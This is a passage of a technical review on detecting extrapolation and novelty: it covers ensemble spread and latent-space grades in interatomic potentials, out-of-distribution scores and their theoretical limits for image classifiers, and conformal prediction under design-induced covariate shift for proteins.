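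Kurniawan and colleagues then squeezed and stretched perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum calculations. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the natural spacing, but further out the errors often grew faster than the ensembles' spread. For diamond, most of the true energies fell outside the band of one standard deviation, though such a band should miss only about a third. Diamond's energy should rise when it is stretched, but the predicted curve went flat, and the ensemble members largely agreed on it.

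The training data included more than 750 configurations of diamond, but these were snapshots of warm, vibrating crystals. The test crystals were evenly scaled, and they hardly overlapped with the training snapshots when Kurniawan and colleagues plotted both along the two main directions of variation in the networks' inputs.

The spread rose a little as the crystals left the training data, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials (for graphene and graphite it took distortions of up to 20%), and SchNet, a potential with a different architecture, behaved similarly. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that spread can signal extrapolation but doesn't reliably show how far it has gone.

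They could not fully explain the fall. Each node's output is limited to between −1 and 1, so the nodes might all settle at their limits far from the data and stop responding. This happened in very compressed graphene, but many nodes were also at their limits near the natural spacing, where the predictions were fine. Switching off more nodes in the dropout ensemble widened the band for stretched diamond but made little difference for compressed diamond. With 80% switched off, the network no longer learned the shape of the curve.

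Spread can be a poor guide to error even without deliberate extrapolation. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained four copies of a potential for molecules and tested them on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between spread and energy error was 0.229. Labelling the half with the smaller spread as reliable was right 57.6% of the time, whereas calling every prediction reliable would have been right 60% of the time. A small classifier they trained on the potential's internal features was right 71.6% of the time. But it learned from examples with known errors, so it could fail on molecules unlike those examples.

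### A distance grade for potentials that cover most elements

*Foundation potentials* are single models trained on very large datasets that span much of the periodic table. Training an ensemble of them takes a lot of compute. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) instead compute a warning signal from the features that one potential already produces for each atom. This typically adds a few percent to the running time.

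One method groups the training atoms of each element into clusters in feature space. The program assigns each new atom to the nearest cluster, computes its Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre, and divides that distance by a threshold. The threshold is the median distance of the cluster's training atoms plus three times a robust estimate of the standard deviation of those distances. The program raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds 1, as it does for about 2 to 5% of the training atoms. This ratio is also called $\gamma$, but it is not the D-optimality grade. Using several clusters reduces the problem of gaps that Shuang and colleagues found.

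Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained a foundation potential on the OMat24 dataset and applied it to SMAX, a dataset with more extreme atomic arrangements. The grade, averaged over each atom's neighbourhood, flagged 28.9% of the atoms. The mean force error was 0.123 eV/Å for accepted atoms and 8.4 eV/Å for flagged ones. With a potential of the same design that was also trained on SMAX, the grade flagged only 3.0%.

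A minority of enormous errors raised the mean for the flagged atoms. The distribution of errors gives a more sober picture, and Lysogorskiy and colleagues report it for a smaller potential that they trained on 30,000 OMat24 structures. Combining their figures gives the share of atoms with a force error above 1 eV/Å, using the grade without averaging:

| Test atoms | Share flagged | Large errors among accepted atoms | Large errors among flagged atoms |
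|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out OMat24 | 13% | 2.5% | 11% |
| SMAX | 45% | 12% | 46% |

In both datasets, the chance of a large error is roughly four times as high when an atom is flagged. But about nine in ten flagged atoms in the familiar data have no large error, and about one in eight accepted atoms in the unfamiliar data has one. Lysogorskiy and colleagues also used the grade to filter predictions for crystals close to the training data of another foundation potential. Discarding a fifth of the crystals reduced the mean energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

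The choice of features mattered more than the choice of distance. Many alarms use a network's last hidden layer. In this potential, that layer depends on only 17 numbers, but the arrangement of seven neighbours already has 18 degrees of freedom. Different arrangements can therefore have the same features, which researchers call *feature collapse*. Lysogorskiy and colleagues constructed pairs of 50-neighbour arrangements whose atoms were about 5.9 Å apart on average even after the best alignment, but whose features agreed to about one part in a billion. No alarm that uses only those features can tell such a pair apart, however much data it has.

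Lysogorskiy and colleagues therefore used an earlier stage of the potential, where each atom has 7,194 features, and compressed these to 128 by a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. This version ranked errors well, but with all six elements they tried, it failed to raise an alarm as they pulled the atoms of a crystal apart.

The likely reason is that all the features shrink towards zero as an atom's neighbours pass beyond the cutoff. The sizes of the feature vectors in the training data vary so widely that zero doesn't look unusual. Suppose the training sizes are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Their mean is 278 and their standard deviation 419, so zero is well within one standard deviation of the mean. On a logarithmic scale the same sizes are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a size of one millionth, at −6, is nearly seven standard deviations from the mean. Lysogorskiy and colleagues made a similar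 change by scaling every feature vector to the same length before the projection and adding the logarithms of the original lengths as three extra features.

| Method | Rank correlation with force error on SMAX | Detects compression | Detects stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three potentials | 0.846 | yes | yes |
| Mahalanobis grade, unscaled features | 0.600 | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis grade, scaled features and log lengths | 0.539 | yes | yes |
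| D-optimality grade per cluster, same scaled features | 0.514 | yes | yes |
| Mahalanobis grade, last hidden layer | 0.468 | yes | yes |

They chose the scaled features despite the lower correlation. The choice seems right for an alarm, because a rank correlation over hundreds of thousands of atoms can be high even when the alarm fails completely on one kind of input.

A program can also use the grade to steer a simulation towards new arrangements, because it can calculate the direction in which the grade increases. Lysogorskiy and colleagues started with 50 configurations of aluminium and added 200 more, either from an ordinary simulation or from one pushed towards higher grades. The configurations from the pushed simulation gave a potential with about half the force error on liquid aluminium (0.018 against 0.038 eV/Å), but a slightly larger error below about 700 kelvin.

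### Why an ensemble can rank errors well and still be overconfident

The ensemble of three potentials had by far the highest correlation in that comparison, and its spread grew at least 49-fold when the crystals were stretched. This study and the carbon study measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

Because a rank correlation does not depend on the size of the spread, it can be high even when the bands are so narrow that most true values fall outside them, as happened for diamond. In the second tungsten test, the spread in the forces correlated strongly with the error, but the ensemble flagged almost nothing because its threshold was wrong.

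The spread can also fall at the largest errors even when its correlation with error is high. If ten inputs are ordered by increasing error, and the spread rises over the first eight and then falls over the last two, with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 9 and 8, the rank correlation is still 0.95. The stretching test would also miss such a fall, because the ensemble passed if its spread reached ten times the normal value anywhere in the range. In the carbon tests, too, the spread rose before it levelled off.

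The studies also differed in their training data and in what they predicted. The carbon potentials were trained on four forms of carbon, while the other three were trained on 30,000 varied structures. The high correlation was for forces on single atoms. The results for carbon crystals and for molecules were for total energies, which Shuang and colleagues also found harder to judge by spread. None of the studies separates the effects of these differences.

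Atoms move in small steps, so a simulation that drifts away from its training data usually passes through the zone where an ensemble's members disagree more. A program that checks the disagreement at every step can stop the simulation there. Checking only the final arrangement may miss the drift, because the members may agree again by then. A search that jumps straight to a distant design may skip that zone.

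## Image classifiers shown objects they were never taught

An image classifier can receive a photograph of anything at any moment, whereas a simulated crystal moves away from its training data in small steps. The classifier assigns every photograph to one of the classes in its training data, even when the object belongs to none of them. Most tests of methods for detecting such photographs use ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them animal species and breeds.

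An image can be new to a classifier in two ways. In a *semantic shift*, it shows an object from outside the list of classes, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. In a *covariate shift*, the object belongs to a listed class but looks different from the training examples, like a dog in fog or a cartoon of a dog, so the classifier can still answer correctly. The classifier should raise an alarm when the class is new, but most users would rather have the right answer than an alarm when only the appearance has changed.

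*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detectors distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 images well from butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped photographs and photographs with small changes designed to mislead a network. But the novelty scores of these four groups overlapped heavily, so a high score did not show which kind of novelty had caused it.

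### Confidence, distance and a mixture of the two

A classifier works in two stages. It first turns the image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and from these it computes one number per class, the *logit* $f_k(x)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The oldest common score is the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

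The *energy score*, in its simplest form, keeps only the denominator:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

For both scores, a low value counts as a sign of novelty. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same MSP as logits of 1 and −4, about 0.993, but the energy scores are 10.0 and 1.0.

Other scores use the features directly. The class-wise Mahalanobis distance gives each class its own centre $\mu_k$ and measures the distance to the nearest one:

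$$M(x) = \min_k\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_k).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, describes the spread of images around their class centres. A recent variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1.

Hybrid scores use both features and logits. *Virtual-logit matching* (ViM) finds the directions in which the re-centred training features vary most, and takes the part $r(x)$ of a new feature vector that lies outside them. It then treats the length of that part as the logit of an extra class, "none of these":

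$$V(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\|r(x)\|}}{e^{\alpha\|r(x)\|} + \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images matches that of the largest ordinary logit. A high $V(x)$ signals a novel input.

### A cat with wings

Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs using two features, outline pointedness and snout length. Cats average (4, 0) and dogs (0, 4), and within each class the features are independent, each with a variance of 1. The cat logit is the first feature and the dog logit is the second. An airplane, with its pointed wings and small nose, has features (4.5, 0.5).

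| Image | Features | MSP | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | (4, 0) | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Airplane | (4.5, 0.5) | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Small dog with pointed ears | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 2.7 | 8 |

The classifier labels the airplane a cat with a probability of 0.98. The airplane's energy is higher than the average cat's, and it lies closer to the centre of the cats than most cats do (their squared distance averages 2). The dog is the strangest image in the table by all three scores, even though it belongs to a class the classifier was trained on.

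A third feature that measured the amount of sky could help. If pets had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on this feature, an airplane with a value of 3 would have a squared distance of 36.5. ViM could detect it too, because the pets hardly vary in that direction. But sky doesn't help to separate cats from dogs, so training would not lead the network to measure it.

### The wrong question

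Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a general fault. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose, and feature scores measure whether the image's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

They reproduced the toy example with real networks. One network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and they then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

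The opposite error occurs on ImageNet itself. Many of its photographs show several nameable objects, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any one label even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, confidence scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a collection of textures, however, the networks were as confident about striped patterns as about ImageNet photographs.

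Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel images as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. This error rate, called FPR95, also averaged over 60% for the energy score and two other confidence scores.

The same scores did worse on text. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The unfamiliar examples came from other English datasets. About 95% of the pairs from SNLI, which consists of image captions, passed as familiar, no better than chance. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, they report 83 to 88% in their results table but above 92% in the text. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data.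 This makes it a covariate shift, and BART may well label the pairs correctly.

The researchers tested whether better use of the features could solve the problem by training an "oracle" for each set of novel images. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images. No real detector could be trained this way. Even with the largest network they tried, the oracle could not completely separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

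A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch, so Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses those features. For example, if novel images surrounded the familiar ones, a linear classifier could not separate the two groups, but distance from the centre could. The shortfall is also not always large. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted similar linear detectors to 11 ImageNet networks and reached an average AUROC of 0.989 over five sets of novel images.

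The larger difficulty is that a detector has to work without knowing which features matter. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in familiar and novel images together and kept only the top 32 to 256, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants.

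Irrelevant features make novel images much harder to detect because they add random variation to the distance. For familiar images with $d$ independent, normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Suppose a novel image differs by four standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in all the others. This adds 16 to its squared distance on average. With 32 features, the standard deviation is 8, so the shift is easy to see and the AUROC is about 0.88. With 2,048 features, as in the common network ResNet-50, the standard deviation is 64 and the AUROC falls to about 0.57.

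Combining the two kinds of score did not reliably help. ViM and a simple sum of MSP and Mahalanobis scores did well on textures but had no consistent advantage on the other sets.

### How more data can weaken the alarm

Epistemic uncertainty might seem the right quantity to use, because it comes from a lack of data. For a classifier with uncertain parameters $\theta$, the total uncertainty about the label $y$ splits into two parts:

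$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each plausible version of the model. The second, the epistemic part, measures how much the versions disagree.

If two cat-dog classifiers in an ensemble give an airplane a 90% and a 10% chance of being a cat, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each classifier alone has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, which is enough to trigger an alarm. After training on many more cats and dogs, the classifiers settle on nearly the same boundary, and both give the airplane a 90% chance of being a cat. The epistemic part is then zero, although neither classifier has learned anything about airplanes.

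Li and colleagues showed this with a linear layer on fixed features, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range of plausible parameters shrank and detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single model.

The argument applies most clearly to models whose parameters the familiar data can fully determine. More runs of the two-setting machine at equal settings would not have made its models agree at unequal settings, and a Gaussian process emulator keeps its full variance far from its runs, however many there are. Whether more familiar data weaken the alarm for an image classifier depends on the classifier's design and on how the modeller represents uncertainty.

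### Strange images with high likelihood

A generative model addresses novelty more directly by learning a probability density $p(x)$ over whole images, without class labels. A detector can then flag any image whose density is low. However, *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles that gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which the detector would therefore miss.

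The average log-likelihood of novel images from a distribution $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the novel images and the KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The second term lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images, as one would hope. But if the novel images are simple and vary little, their entropy is low, and the first term can more than make up for the second.

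For instance, suppose familiar images have 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and novel images are the same except that the standard deviation is 0.5. Under a model that matches the familiar distribution exactly, the novel images have a higher log-likelihood, by 1,152 on average. Yet the model would practically never generate one, because the images it generates lie about 55 units from the origin, within 1 or so, and the novel ones lie about 28 units away. The density is highest near the origin, but in 3,072 dimensions that region has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability.

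Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed checking whether the likelihoods of new inputs are typical of the training data, which flags unusually high values as well as low ones. This check detected several of the datasets that plain likelihood had missed. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show that regions around low-dimensional surfaces can also have high density but contain little probability. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension, and report matching or beating the best earlier results from the same kinds of model.

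Researchers have not agreed on a full explanation. *Resultant* (2024) lists several other explanations, including the complexity of the images and the curvature that some architectures build into a model. It notes that complexity cannot be the reason when both sets of images are equally complex.

Whether an input counts as typical also depends on what the detector measures. Compared with the familiar images above, a point at the origin has an extremely unusual length, but the average of its 3,072 values is 0, which is ordinary.

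Even a flawless density would not give the probability that an input is novel. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

Whether an input is novel depends on $q(x)$, the density of novel inputs, which the training data don't contain. An input with a low density $p(x)$ among familiar inputs is probably still familiar if its $q(x)$ is far lower.

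Li and colleagues illustrate the point with familiar data centred on 0 and novel data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 ranks larger values as stranger and reaches 0.92, the highest possible score for these data. But it succeeds only because the novel data lie above 0. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the true density would still score 0.86. The true density is therefore the safer choice when the distribution of the novel data, $q$, is unknown.

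Density also depends on how the data are represented. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value looks equally familiar. If the same inputs are recorded as $x^2$, the density is highest near 0, so small values look the most familiar. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the same in both representations.

A model that fits the familiar data more closely may therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the features of ImageNet photographs. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariances with a cruder one, the fit to the familiar data worsened but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

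### When no detector can succeed

These failures concern particular scores, but some limits apply to every possible method. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn its task from familiar examples alone. Let $\alpha$ be the share of novel inputs. The detector's overall error is

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}},$$

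where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows. It must do so for every allowed combination of familiar and novel data.

Learning to detect novel inputs is impossible if familiar and novel inputs can have any combination of distributions. In the extreme case, the two distributions are the same. The best policy is then to accept every input if 10% are novel and to reject every input if 90% are. The training examples are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which policy to use.

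A detector can fail even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Suppose familiar inputs take a million equally likely values, and the detector has 1,000 examples. If it rejects every value missing from the examples, it rejects at least 99.9% of familiar inputs. If it accepts some missing values, the novel inputs may all be among them. A larger sample would solve this for a million values, but whatever the sample size, familiar inputs could have too many values for it to cover.

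In their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that, without overlap, standard neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but even a small colour photograph has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

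Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and found more exceptions to it. They distinguish *uniform* learning, where one fixed number of examples is enough for every allowed case, from *non-uniform* learning, where some finite number is always enough but depends on the case and can't be known in advance.

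| What one assumes about the data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs don't overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | possible | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | possible | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
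| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | impossible | impossible |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | possible | impossible |

The result in the first row holds for every rule and disproves a more optimistic conjecture by Fang and colleagues. For any rule, there are cases in which its error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or arbitrarily close to it. If 10% of inputs are novel, this value is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything.

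Simple algorithms succeed in both cases. If a gap of width $\tau$ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the detector accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. If the familiar region is convex, it accepts any input in the convex hull of the examples. Both methods can need an enormous number of examples in high dimensions, as the hull tests on images showed for the convex hull method. The distance method needs far fewer if the inputs lie near a surface of low dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

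### What the best detectors achieve

Results on those benchmarks have improved a great deal. The table gives the FPR95 for five sets of novel images, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data. The first two columns are for Swin-T, a fairly small network, and come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes the score used in the second column. The last column is for EVA02-L, a larger network with much more pretraining, and comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026).

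| Novel images | Swin-T, MSP | Swin-T, Vendi score | EVA02-L, best of 21 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 37.3% | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 49.3% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 60.9% | 42.9% | 21.2% |
| Hand-checked new classes (NINCO) | 61.2% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
| Classes close to ImageNet's (SSB-hard) | 80.9% | 70.0% | 33.1% |

The results in the last column are somewhat better than a user could expect, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score separately for each set, which a user can't do for kinds of images that haven't appeared yet. But some of the older sets contain images that belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse FPR95.

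Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which objects are new to a network. EVA02-L reached an FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, against 56 to 83% for MSP with the networks that Li and colleagues tested. But EVA02-L's pretraining included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in networks with this pretraining, and they attribute the improvement to the overlap. Better detection of objects seen in pretraining is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how well a network detects objects it has never seen.

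Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from ImageNet's mistakes. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not confidently assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with the most similar classes and kept the 655 that clearly showed something else. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. EVA02-L with its best score accepted 65.0% of these images. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4%, and ResNet-50, with about 26 million, accepted 80.2%. People had already mistaken each image for a familiar class, so these figures describe close lookalikes, not novelty in general.

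Models that connect images with text offer another approach. They compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of *negative labels*, the names of other things. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on familiar names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x, t_c)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, \hat{t}_m)}.$$

Here $a$ measures the similarity between an image and a name, $t_c$ are the familiar names and $\hat{t}_m$ the negative ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. With these as negative labels, the best model accepted about 51% of the 655 images. With the true names of the novel objects, it accepted 6%. The features were good enough to separate most of these images, but the detector lacked information about which novel objects might appear. Li and colleagues' results on the choice of relevant features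 point to the same lack of information.

### Training on sample outliers

One can supply some of that knowledge by giving the classifier examples of novelty. In *outlier exposure*, the training loss has a second term that rewards equal probabilities for all classes on a set of outliers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

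Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ assigns the same probability to every class, and $\alpha$ now sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. It improved detection for most sets of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look very unlike the outliers. But it also reduced accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes by more than 10%.

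Adding an explicit class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Lee and Kang measured how much of the benefit carries over to new kinds of outlier. They left the classifier alone and fitted only the detector, first with sample images from the same novel set that they tested on, then with samples from the other sets only:

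| Familiar data | AUROC without outliers | Outliers from the tested set | Outliers from other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector did worse than one that had used no outliers. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets.

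Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the average novel image in the tested set differs from the average familiar one by a vector of length $D$, measured in units of the data's spread, and let $\theta$ be the angle between that vector and the corresponding one for the other sets. A linear detector fitted to the other sets loses $D(1-\cos\theta)$ of its separation. The cosine averaged about 0.42 for inputs that reveal which class an image resembles, such as the raw features, so the detector lost most of its separation. It averaged 0.91 for summaries that hide the class, such as a sorted list of the distances to all class centres. Using one sample set to choose a single constant did no measurable harm, so light use of outliers seems safe.

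### Catching errors instead of novelty

Some of the criticism is weaker if the alarm is meant to catch wrong answers. Low confidence about a photograph with several objects is then a reasonable warning, because the classifier may well pick the wrong object. Accepting sentence pairs from SNLI is not a failure if BART labels them correctly. Li and colleagues agree that users may prefer a classifier that can handle noisy images, or scans from another hospital, to one that only reports the change.

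The best results of 2025 and 2026 are little evidence of how well an alarm for wrong answers would work, because they cover only new classes. A test of such an alarm would have to compare its scores on right and wrong answers, including answers about altered images of familiar objects. For new classes, detecting novelty and detecting errors are the same task, since a classifier with a fixed list of labels is wrong about every image of a new class. If a classifier that was never taught airplanes calls one a cat with a probability of 0.98, an alarm that relies on that probability misses both the new class and the error.

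## Proteins designed by optimizing a learned model

A protein engineer chooses each new input, often using the model, whereas an image classifier takes whatever photographs it is given. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The engineer measures a useful property of many variants, such as how brightly they glow, and fits a model that predicts the property from the sequence. Protein engineers call this property *fitness*, whatever it is. A program then searches for a new sequence with high predicted fitness.

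Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, ask whether the engineer can trust the prediction for the sequence that the search returns. The engineer wants a protein better than any measured so far, so the search heads for sequences unlike the measured ones. It also favours sequences that the model happens to overrate. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true fitness of 1, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 1.32 on average. The error on the chosen candidate is then more than three times the typical error, although that candidate is no less familiar than the rest. (Developers who train a language model against a learned reward face the same problem.)

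Engineers often attach a Gaussian process variance or an ensemble's spread to fitness predictions, but neither guarantees how often the true fitness will fall inside the stated interval. Conformal prediction can guarantee this, but only under conditions that a design search may violate.

### Ninety-nine errors and a 90% interval

The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. For a target coverage of 90%, the engineer can proceed as follows:

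1. Set aside 99 measured proteins as a *calibration set*, and fit the model $\mu$ to the others.
2. Predict the fitness of each calibration protein and record the absolute error, $|y_i - \mu(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the 99 errors and call the 90th smallest $q$.
4. For a new protein $x$, report the interval from $\mu(x) - q$ to $\mu(x) + q$.

This works because, if the 100 proteins are exchangeable, the new protein's unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all their errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than $q$ and the interval contains the true fitness. With $n$ calibration proteins and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the engineer uses the calibration error in place $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Eight calibration proteins are too few for a 90% target, because the engineer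 would need the ninth smallest of eight errors, and only an infinite interval would carry the guarantee.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which the search breaks. The error is smaller than about 0.16 for 90% of the 1,000 candidates above, so the chosen candidate would get an interval of roughly 1.16 to 1.48, which excludes its true fitness of 1.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and new proteins. The interval is $2q$ wide for every protein, so its width doesn't indicate whether a protein is unusual. If $q$ is 0.2, the engineer gets 0.5 ± 0.2 for a close relative of the measured proteins and 1.5 ± 0.2 for a design far from all of them.

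To make the interval's width vary with $x$, one can divide each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate $u(x)$, such as an ensemble's spread, before ranking the errors. The interval becomes $\mu(x) \pm q\,u(x)$. It widens far from the data only if $u(x)$ grows there, and with the carbon potentials the ensemble's spread levelled off while the error kept growing.

An engineer would prefer 90% coverage for each individual protein. Vladimir Vovk, Rina Foygel Barber and other statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution and still give useful intervals. Their results concern continuous inputs, which never repeat exactly, but a similar argument works for a rare protein. If each measured protein has a one-in-a-million chance of being the sequence $x$, a dataset of 100 measured proteins includes $x$ with a probability of at most 0.0001.

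If $x$ had a fitness of 1,000 and nothing else changed, the engineer would almost certainly see the same data. A method with 90% coverage at $x$ would then have to include 1,000 in its interval at least 90% of the time, so it must include 1,000 at least 89.99% of the time in the real world too. The same is true of any other value, so the interval usually has to include nearly every possible value. A method can avoid this only by assuming something about the function, such as a limit on how fast fitness changes between similar sequences.

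It is possible to guarantee 90% coverage within every sizeable group of proteins, but this requires larger prediction sets. If each group of interest makes up at least 5% of proteins, an overall coverage target of 99.5% is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one group, they would amount to at most 0.5/5, or 10%, of it. Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude solution.

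### Weighting the errors by where the search goes

A design search causes a covariate shift, because it changes which sequences turn up but not the fitness of any given sequence. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct conformal prediction for such a shift, provided one knows the *likelihood ratio*

$$v(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the distribution that produced the training data, and $\tilde p(x)$ is its probability under the distribution that produces the designs. A ratio of 12 means that the search is 12 times as likely to produce $x$ as the original sampling was.

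Two proteins are enough to show where this ratio comes from. Suppose one of $a$ and $b$ is a calibration protein and the other is a design, but nobody has recorded which is which. The probability of drawing $a$ for calibration and $b$ as the design is $p(a)\,\tilde p(b)$, and the probability of the reverse is $p(b)\,\tilde p(a)$. Dividing both by $p(a)\,p(b)$ gives

$$P(b \text{ is the design}) = \frac{v(b)}{v(a) + v(b)}.$$

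With more proteins, each one's share is still its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. When the two distributions are the same, every ratio is 1, so the shares are equal, as in the plain method.

The engineer then lists the calibration errors from smallest to largest and adds up their shares until the total reaches 90%. The error at that point is $q$. The new protein also has a share, but its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. This keeps the guarantee valid and also makes the alarm possible.

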